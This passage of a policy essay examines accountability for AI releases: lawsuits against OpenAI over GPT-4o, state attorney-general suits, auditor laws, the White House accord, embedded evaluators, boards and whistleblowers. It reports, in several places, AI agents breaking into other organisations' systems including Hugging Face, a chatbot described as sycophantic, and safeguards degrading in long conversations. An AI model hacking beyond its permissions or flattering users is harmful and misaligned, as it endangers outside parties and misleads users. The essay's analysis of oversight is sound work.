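The allegation about test results is the best documented. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 100% in one sensitive category of safety tests when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% when they held a conversation over several turns. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI concealed a known flaw.

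However, their own complaint alleges only that OpenAI discovered the problem either during the shortened tests or in the months after the launch. If OpenAI knew in May 2024, its single-question scores were misleading when it relied on them. If it learned later, the original certificate could have been honest, and any fault would lie in continuing to offer the model without a warning. The 73.5% score comes from a test reported in 2025, so it can't show what another week of testing in 2024 would have found. Even so, OpenAI was selling a product for long conversations, and testing some of these seems an obvious and fairly cheap precaution.

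The lawyers also quote former employees by name. William Saunders, a research engineer, described safety work that was "rushed and not very solid". Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of very capable AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These accounts are more useful than anonymous ones, but they describe the company's general habits and don't identify a skipped test. The lawyers add that Altman, asked in April 2025 about departures from the safety teams, pointed to OpenAI's track record. A record with earlier models is some evidence, but it is weaker than the shipowner's because his record was with the same ship.

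OpenAI has mainly disputed that it caused the boy's death. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports its argument that his misuse of the platform was responsible. Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case* adds that the company pointed to existing risk factors and to Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. It is doubtful whether text written by a company's own model counts as other people's content. The misuse argument could succeed even if the tests were badly rushed, because a careless company isn't liable in negligence for harm it did not cause.

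The parents also claim strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. If the court accepts this theory, they could win compensation without proving that anyone rushed, though evidence of rushing would still matter for punitive damages. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article published by the University of Minnesota Law School, says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to chatbots, because courts have usually treated software as a service. It expects the negligence claims to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

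No court had ruled on those questions when a California judge made the first important procedural decision. In February 2026, he coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' shared claim that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and caused psychological harm.

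A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns two deaths. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it because of a similar case in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue. The ruling let the claims proceed in federal court but did not decide whether they were true.

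### The states and the FTC

State attorneys general have an easier route than the families, because a deception claim doesn't require proof that a rushed test led to a death. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims that include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with public health or safety). The state wants up to $10,000 per violation. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. According to Fox Business's *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida repeats the allegations that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o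 to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled the safety staff.

On 14 October, eight more states sued separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also allege that it did too little safety testing between releases. They cite whistleblowers, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and OpenAI's own account of the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

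Some of the states ask for more than money. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that Arkansas wants a pause on testing of advanced models. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) describes a proposal to limit OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If a court granted that limit, a consumer protection case would put a condition on development that no federal statute imposes.

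Arizona's deception claims against OpenAI are specific. The state alleges that OpenAI concealed features that made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and objects to ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's app store, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Courts often dismiss vague praise as ordinary advertising, so a rating or a claim about a named protection gives the states a stronger basis for a case than a general promise that ChatGPT is safe. KJZZ's *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms* (2026) also quotes Arizona's allegation that OpenAI "put profits over safety" in its rush to launch the first such chatbot, but that allegation is mostly about motive.

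Outsiders should not count the eight complaints as eight independent findings. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states also have their own motives. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that similar consumer protection claims won $942 million from Meta, and that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. These motives don't make the states' claims false, just as a developer's interest in revenue doesn't make its claims false.

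OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". Its protections for teenagers may reduce harm now, but recent features aren't evidence of what the company knew when it made earlier claims. OpenAI also asked for industry-wide rules, which is a reasonable policy but doesn't establish whether its own statements were accurate.

California's attorney general joined the litigation in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

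The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage and covers more companies. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The inquiry could let the agency compare public claims with internal records, but confirming it is neither an allegation nor a finding.

| Case | Main subject | Latest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Raine and eleven coordinated cases | Product liability; in Raine, also rushed testing | February 2026: paused until a trial judge took over; more cases expected to join in October |
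| Lyons | Product liability, negligence and unfair competition | April 2026: judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
| Florida | Deception, negligence and suppressed warnings | Filed June 2026; allegations |
| Eight states | Unfounded safety claims and insufficient testing | Filed October 2026; still described as allegations on 4 December |
| California | Deceptive safety claims and public nuisance | Reported November 2026; allegations |
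| FTC inquiry | AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Confirmed September 2026 |

The description of the eight state suits on 4 December comes from *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). None of the rulings above decided whether OpenAI had tested too little or misled the public.

### The danger of hindsight

After a disaster, people easily find the one warning that came true and forget the others. Kamin and Rachlinski measured this effect in a 1995 experiment about a city deciding whether to pay for flood protection. Of the participants who judged the risk beforehand, 24% thought the precaution worthwhile. Of those who acted as jurors after learning of a flood, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. Telling jurors to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

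Judges and investigators can reduce the problem by reconstructing what information the developer had when it signed. They should leave out later test results and look at all the warnings from that release, including the ones that proved wrong. If staff raised 40 concerns and the developer investigated 39, its failure to investigate the last one looks more like an oversight than a policy. If managers dismissed all 40 because of the launch date, the developer would be at fault even if only one concern proved right.

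A bad outcome is still evidence about the certifier. In the earlier worked example, a certifier free of pressure passed 10% of unsafe models and a pressured one passed 60%. If the two kinds are equally common and a certified model turns out to be unsafe, the chance that a pressured certifier passed it is 60 out of 70, or about 86%. But about one in seven such failures would come from a certifier who had kept to the higher standard, so an accident is a reason to investigate, not proof of fault. Clifford is right that the outcome doesn't change whether the shipowner is guilty, but it should change how likely an outsider thinks his guilt is.

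### Whether blame stops people writing memos

If a candid memo can cost a company millions, its lawyers may advise staff not to write one. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors gave companies little credit for weighing costs against safety before an accident, and tended to punish them more for it. A developer that calculated B, P and L in writing, as a careful company should, might therefore look worse in court than one that never calculated them.

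Silence also creates problems for the company. Under Marchand, a board with no safety reports is at legal risk, and under the FTC's rule a company needs evidence for its claims. Staff also have to write down test results to do their jobs.

Lawmakers could keep some documents out of lawsuits without hiding the facts. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations, and these analyses stay out of most lawsuits, though the original medical records do not. A similar rule for AI could protect a pre-mortem in which staff imagine how a release might fail. It should not protect test scores, the dates of the tests or the reply of the person who overrode a warning, because injured people would lose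 their best evidence.

### Fairness to developers that record their doubts

Two developers might each find that a filter misses some dangerous requests in one language. At one company, the tester writes a memo, the head of safety answers it, and the company launches with that language switched off. At the other, the tester mentions the problem in passing and nothing happens. If both models later cause harm, a lawyer can read the first company's memo to a jury, but there is no written record of the problem at the second.

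Judging by documents alone would punish the better company. A fair judge would ask what each developer did about the warning, and would treat the second company's failure to record it as part of its carelessness. The law does this only partly. Negligence covers a company that should have known about a danger, but punitive damages in California require that someone senior actually knew, so a company can benefit from keeping its leaders ignorant.

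Outsiders can correct for some of this when they assess blame. If a developer has promised to record dissent, outsiders can ask for the record of a disputed release and treat its absence as a broken promise. They should also give the developer credit if management answered an objection with reasons, even if the answer proved wrong. Anthropic described its November finding on AI-assisted research as uncertain. If critics quoted that word as proof of bad faith, they would give the company a reason to leave it out of the next system card.

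## Auditors, embedded evaluators, boards and whistleblowers

Courts usually examine a release only after something has gone wrong. A check on the sign-off can do more good earlier, while somebody can still overrule the people who want to launch. Auditors, evaluators who work inside the company, directors, and employees who report misconduct could all provide one. How well each of them withstands commercial pressure depends on five questions:

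1. Who appoints the people who do the checking?
2. Who pays them, and do they need the company to hire them again?
3. What may they see?
4. Can they publish their findings without the company's permission?
5. Can they stop a release, or make somebody else stop it?

AI companies still choose the people who check them, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform there.

### California's rules for auditors

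Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets an auditor with the expertise to assess AI risks apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become an "independent verification organization". The applicant proposes the tests and measures it would use. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the applicant is free of "operational or management dependence" on that company.

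From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" audit in California without joining a public register. A covered audit assesses the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. A guide for companies on the legal website Mondaq (2026) adds that auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not review their own earlier work. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit, say how to fix any deficiencies, and include a signed statement that the audit followed the law. California will not require a signature from the executive who approved the model.

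Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and the definition of a covered audit leaves out some of the most important outside work. On a plain reading, the new independence rules would apply to an audit of whether Anthropic had followed its own safety framework, as SB 53 requires it to, but not to tests of a model's abilities, such as METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5.

The legislature also weakened the rules on jobs. In the drafting history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as they finish. Few people can test frontier models, and a year's ban might have kept some of them out of auditing. But an auditor can now be lenient in the hope of a job, and the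 rule on fees doesn't prevent this.

SB 813 changed even more before it was enacted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, describes a seven-member commission that would have written two sets of standards for AI systems, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The enacted law has no commission, and the agency will instead identify existing standards and decide which auditors are competent, with advice from working groups that must include engineers from AI companies. A developer that wants an audit can choose the designated organisation with the easiest tests.

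Newsom brought the deadlines forward on 18 September in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must publish its designation criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required, and open the register by 1 December 2027 instead of the start of 2029.

### What an audit is worth in court

A 2025 draft of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward, legal protection against claims for personal injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Mondaq considers the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

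An audit could also help the injured person. Suppose an auditor reports that a model's filters fail in long conversations and recommends a fix, but the company launches without it. The injured person could then use the report to show that the company knew about the danger. Under the 2025 draft, the same company might have pointed to its certificate and avoided much of the argument over its liability.

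The protection in the 2025 draft would have given developers a strong reason to hire auditors, but also a reason to hire lenient ones, because any valid certificate would have reduced their liability. Credit-rating agencies faced similar incentives once borrowers began to pay them. The enacted law removes most of the incentive to hire a lenient auditor, but also much of the reason to have a voluntary audit.

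### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits every year from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required independent audits, starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement in response to opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

A yearly audit can be shallow or thorough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of auditing, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification. They want auditors to assess the whole organisation as well as its products, which suits a yearly audit. Developers may release frontier models only weeks apart, so an annual auditor could study how the company makes decisions but would review most releases months late.

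### The White House accord and its deadlines

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 promised four layers of control. Crowell & Moring describe them as follows:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems;
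- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives their reports.

The arrangement would let bad news reach directors without going through the executive who wants to launch. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and gives none of its four layers a stated power to stop a release. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

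The companies could also satisfy the accord with less than an audit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator could test one model without examining the company's controls.

Federal officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House announced that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. A company may therefore hire an auditor a month before it finishes the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor helps find gaps in those standards, but an auditor who helps write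 them will later be judging its own work.

Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord, but the FTC might still act if a company falsely told consumers that an independent auditor had checked its models. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the federal task force on AI, so he would know what the companies had promised. But he would also be enforcing those promises against companies that his task force was working with.

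### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but spend weeks or months inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Amodei called for them on 12 September 2026 in his first essay on slowing the pace of AI. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes his proposal that companies give "employee-like access" to teams that can verify whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for a law, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

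An evaluator with this access could learn things that no system card reports. If Fortune's sources are right about GPT-4o, an evaluator working inside OpenAI could have learned before the launch that the safety team had asked for more time.

Anthropic's first step was narrower than its promise. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, reports that the company had engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic left open the possibility of a longer engagement. Such an investigation can reveal a great deal about the company's controls, but it covers past failures and doesn't make METR present when managers approve the next model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about two weeks after announcing the engagement, and METR's published role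 in that release was a short test of the model's abilities.

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding assessors and was finalising their contracts.

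An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed. Either way, evaluators will learn less if staff think a frank conversation could get them fired. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule that lists what employees may tell evaluators without asking first.

The agreements OpenAI announced in November with four outside organisations give them more access than a short test before a launch would. Critics complain that none of the four can read internal messages. This complaint is serious, because commercial pressure on a sign-off is more likely to show up in a message about the launch date than in the code.

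Neither company's promise lets an embedded evaluator block a release. Anthropic had proposed stronger rules for the whole industry in June. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. Except for confidential information, it could generally publish anything, including complaints about how the developer had treated it. That month, Amodei also wrote that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

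METR had less freedom with Opus 5.5 in September, because Anthropic could edit its summary. The June proposal dealt with reviews of risk reports, not quick tests before a launch, so Anthropic didn't break a promise. But it could have given METR the same freedom by contract, without waiting for Congress.

### METR's $400,000 in credits

Even a committed evaluator can end up depending on the company it investigates. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated the attack. OpenAI gave METR free access to its models, and METR used about $400,000 worth, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

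The credits were not a fee for a favourable report, and they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. METR also had good reasons to accept them, since OpenAI held the records of the incident and an investigation that waited for a grant might have started much later. But the arrangement created three kinds of dependence:

- METR needed OpenAI's goodwill to do work on this scale, and may need it again for the next investigation.
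- OpenAI's credits pay for OpenAI's models, so accepting them also influenced which tool METR used.
- A model from the same family may share the attackers' blind spots. If it tends to see a certain kind of behaviour as harmless, it could overlook that behaviour in the records.

METR could reduce the third problem without giving up the credits. Repeating a random fifth of the analysis with another developer's model, at a similar price, would add about $80,000 to the cost. People would then need to read the records themselves where the models disagreed.

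SB 813 allows payment at market rates and prohibits payment that depends on the result. Free credits don't fit neatly into either category, so it is unclear how the law would treat them. But an auditor that can't do its work without the developer's product might fail the test of operational independence.

Cash payments have a similar effect over time. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so the labs keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, has also called the contracts between evaluators and developers a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Saurous's remark is especially useful because evaluators have good reasons not to say such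 things in public.

### Boards

Boards have the strongest formal powers of any existing check. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can reverse a release. But there is little public evidence of boards using such powers. When companies held back launches in 2026, executives announced and explained the delays. A board might have pressed for a delay in private, or the executives might have acted before it needed to. Outsiders can't tell whether a committee never had reason to object or had reason and never tried.

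The best-known intervention by an AI company's board came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Several of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The directors clearly had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not use it against the staff and investors on whom the company depended. A committee that wants to stop a profitable launch may face the same problem, though delaying one product is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive.

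Boards can also protect an auditor's independence. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed company, not its management, must appoint the financial auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The White House accord requires a board committee to oversee the external auditor, but the published deadlines only require each company to hire one. Letting the committee make the appointment would cost almost nothing, and the auditor would no longer need to please the people whose decisions it reviews, although the committee would still have to care about the share price.

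### Whistleblowers

Employees may already have information that everyone else in this system gets only if someone decides to share it. The people who told reporters about the GPT-4o launch had such information, as did the whistleblower who passed on Boeing's survey.

SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their own managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell their officers and directors what comes through it. The Act exempts these reports from public-records requests, which protects the employee's identity but also keeps the warning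 from the public.

These rules leave several gaps. An engineer on the product team who sees a manager cut the tests might not count as safety staff, although California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected violation of the law to the government. A tester who feels that a model's behaviour is slightly off, as some did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, is not reporting a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so Balesni and Korbak might have had no protection under it even if their account of their dismissal is correct.

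In May 2024 the press revealed that former employees could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. Any safety researcher who left before that had a large financial reason to keep quiet, and outsiders reading the company's certificates would not have known this.

Even with better protection, a whistleblower can't stop a release. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a false statement, but that usually takes much longer than the few days between a skipped test and a launch. Whistleblowers mostly influence the next decision, by making managers think that someone will eventually find out.

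### Plans to take the choice away from the company

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations on stronger rules, and his administration published them in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals to license auditors, to consider having state officials assign them to companies, and to protect contractors and former employees who report dangers. Of all these plans, state assignment comes closest to the Gujarat reform. But companies would still pay for their audits, and a surcharge on audit fees would fund a public computing service. If companies can negotiate the size of an audit, the surcharge would give them a small additional reason to keep it small.

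UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from the Anadolu news agency, describes a proposal under which licensed auditors would have sufficient access to models and give regulators unredacted findings. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. The shutdown power would not require the state to approve a model before release.

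None of these recommendations was law in early December. Wiblin, who advocates the plan, notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. He expects the main threat to come from the courts.

Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were talking about an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his example. FINRA is a private body funded by American brokers. It can fine or expel them because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency supervises its work. An AI body without that backing could only embarrass a member, and the member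 could then leave.

Unlike separate contracts, a shared body could pay evaluators from a common fund and apply the same tests to everyone, so no company could shop for an easier evaluator. But its members would all profit from lenient standards, and large developers could write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. The accord's plan for regular meetings on standards may also raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring, who note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development.

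Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals have the skill to do this and gain from finding faults, so they would be less likely than a paid auditor to be lenient. But they would also have reasons to exaggerate, and a developer would be unlikely to give its closest competitor the access that a thorough test needs.

### When a finding has to change the decision

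Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about a failed check, and a duty to fix what testers find.

A rough calculation supports her view. Suppose a model is unsafe, and an outside check prevents its release only if the checker gets the evidence (80% likely), recognises the problem (70%), reports it plainly (80%) and persuades the company to act (50%). The check would then prevent the release about 22% of the time. Full access to the evidence would raise this only to 28%, while a legal duty to act on the finding would raise it to 45%.

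These numbers are invented, and they leave out how companies would respond. A developer that must obey an auditor has more reason to restrict what the auditor sees and to argue over the wording of its findings. If access and plain reporting both fell to 60%, a binding finding would prevent the release only 25% of the time, little better than before. A duty to act therefore needs a legal right to the evidence and freedom to report it. Audits are also limited by the quality of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results mean much outside the test settings.

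The table applies the five questions to each check. The last two rows are proposals.

| Check | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | Can it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under California's 2026 laws | The company, if it wants an audit | The company; a designated organisation's fee may not depend on the result | What the company agrees to show | The report goes to the company | No |
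| External auditor under the White House accord | The company | Not specified in the published terms | The company's controls and monitoring | It reports to a board committee | No stated power |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Still unsettled in October 2026 | OpenAI offers code, models, data and staff; Anthropic promised "employee-like access" | Depends on the contract | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI organisation | Any report it demands | No duty to publish | Yes, by reversing the decision |
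| Whistleblower | Nobody | The employer, while the job lasts | Whatever the job reveals | SB 53 protects reports to officials and inside the company | No |
| Licensed auditor in California's November plan | Possibly the state | The company | "Sufficient access" to models | Unredacted findings go to regulators | Not itself; officials could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Industry standards body | Its members, if it copies FINRA | Its members, if it copies FINRA | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Only if members or the law give it that power |
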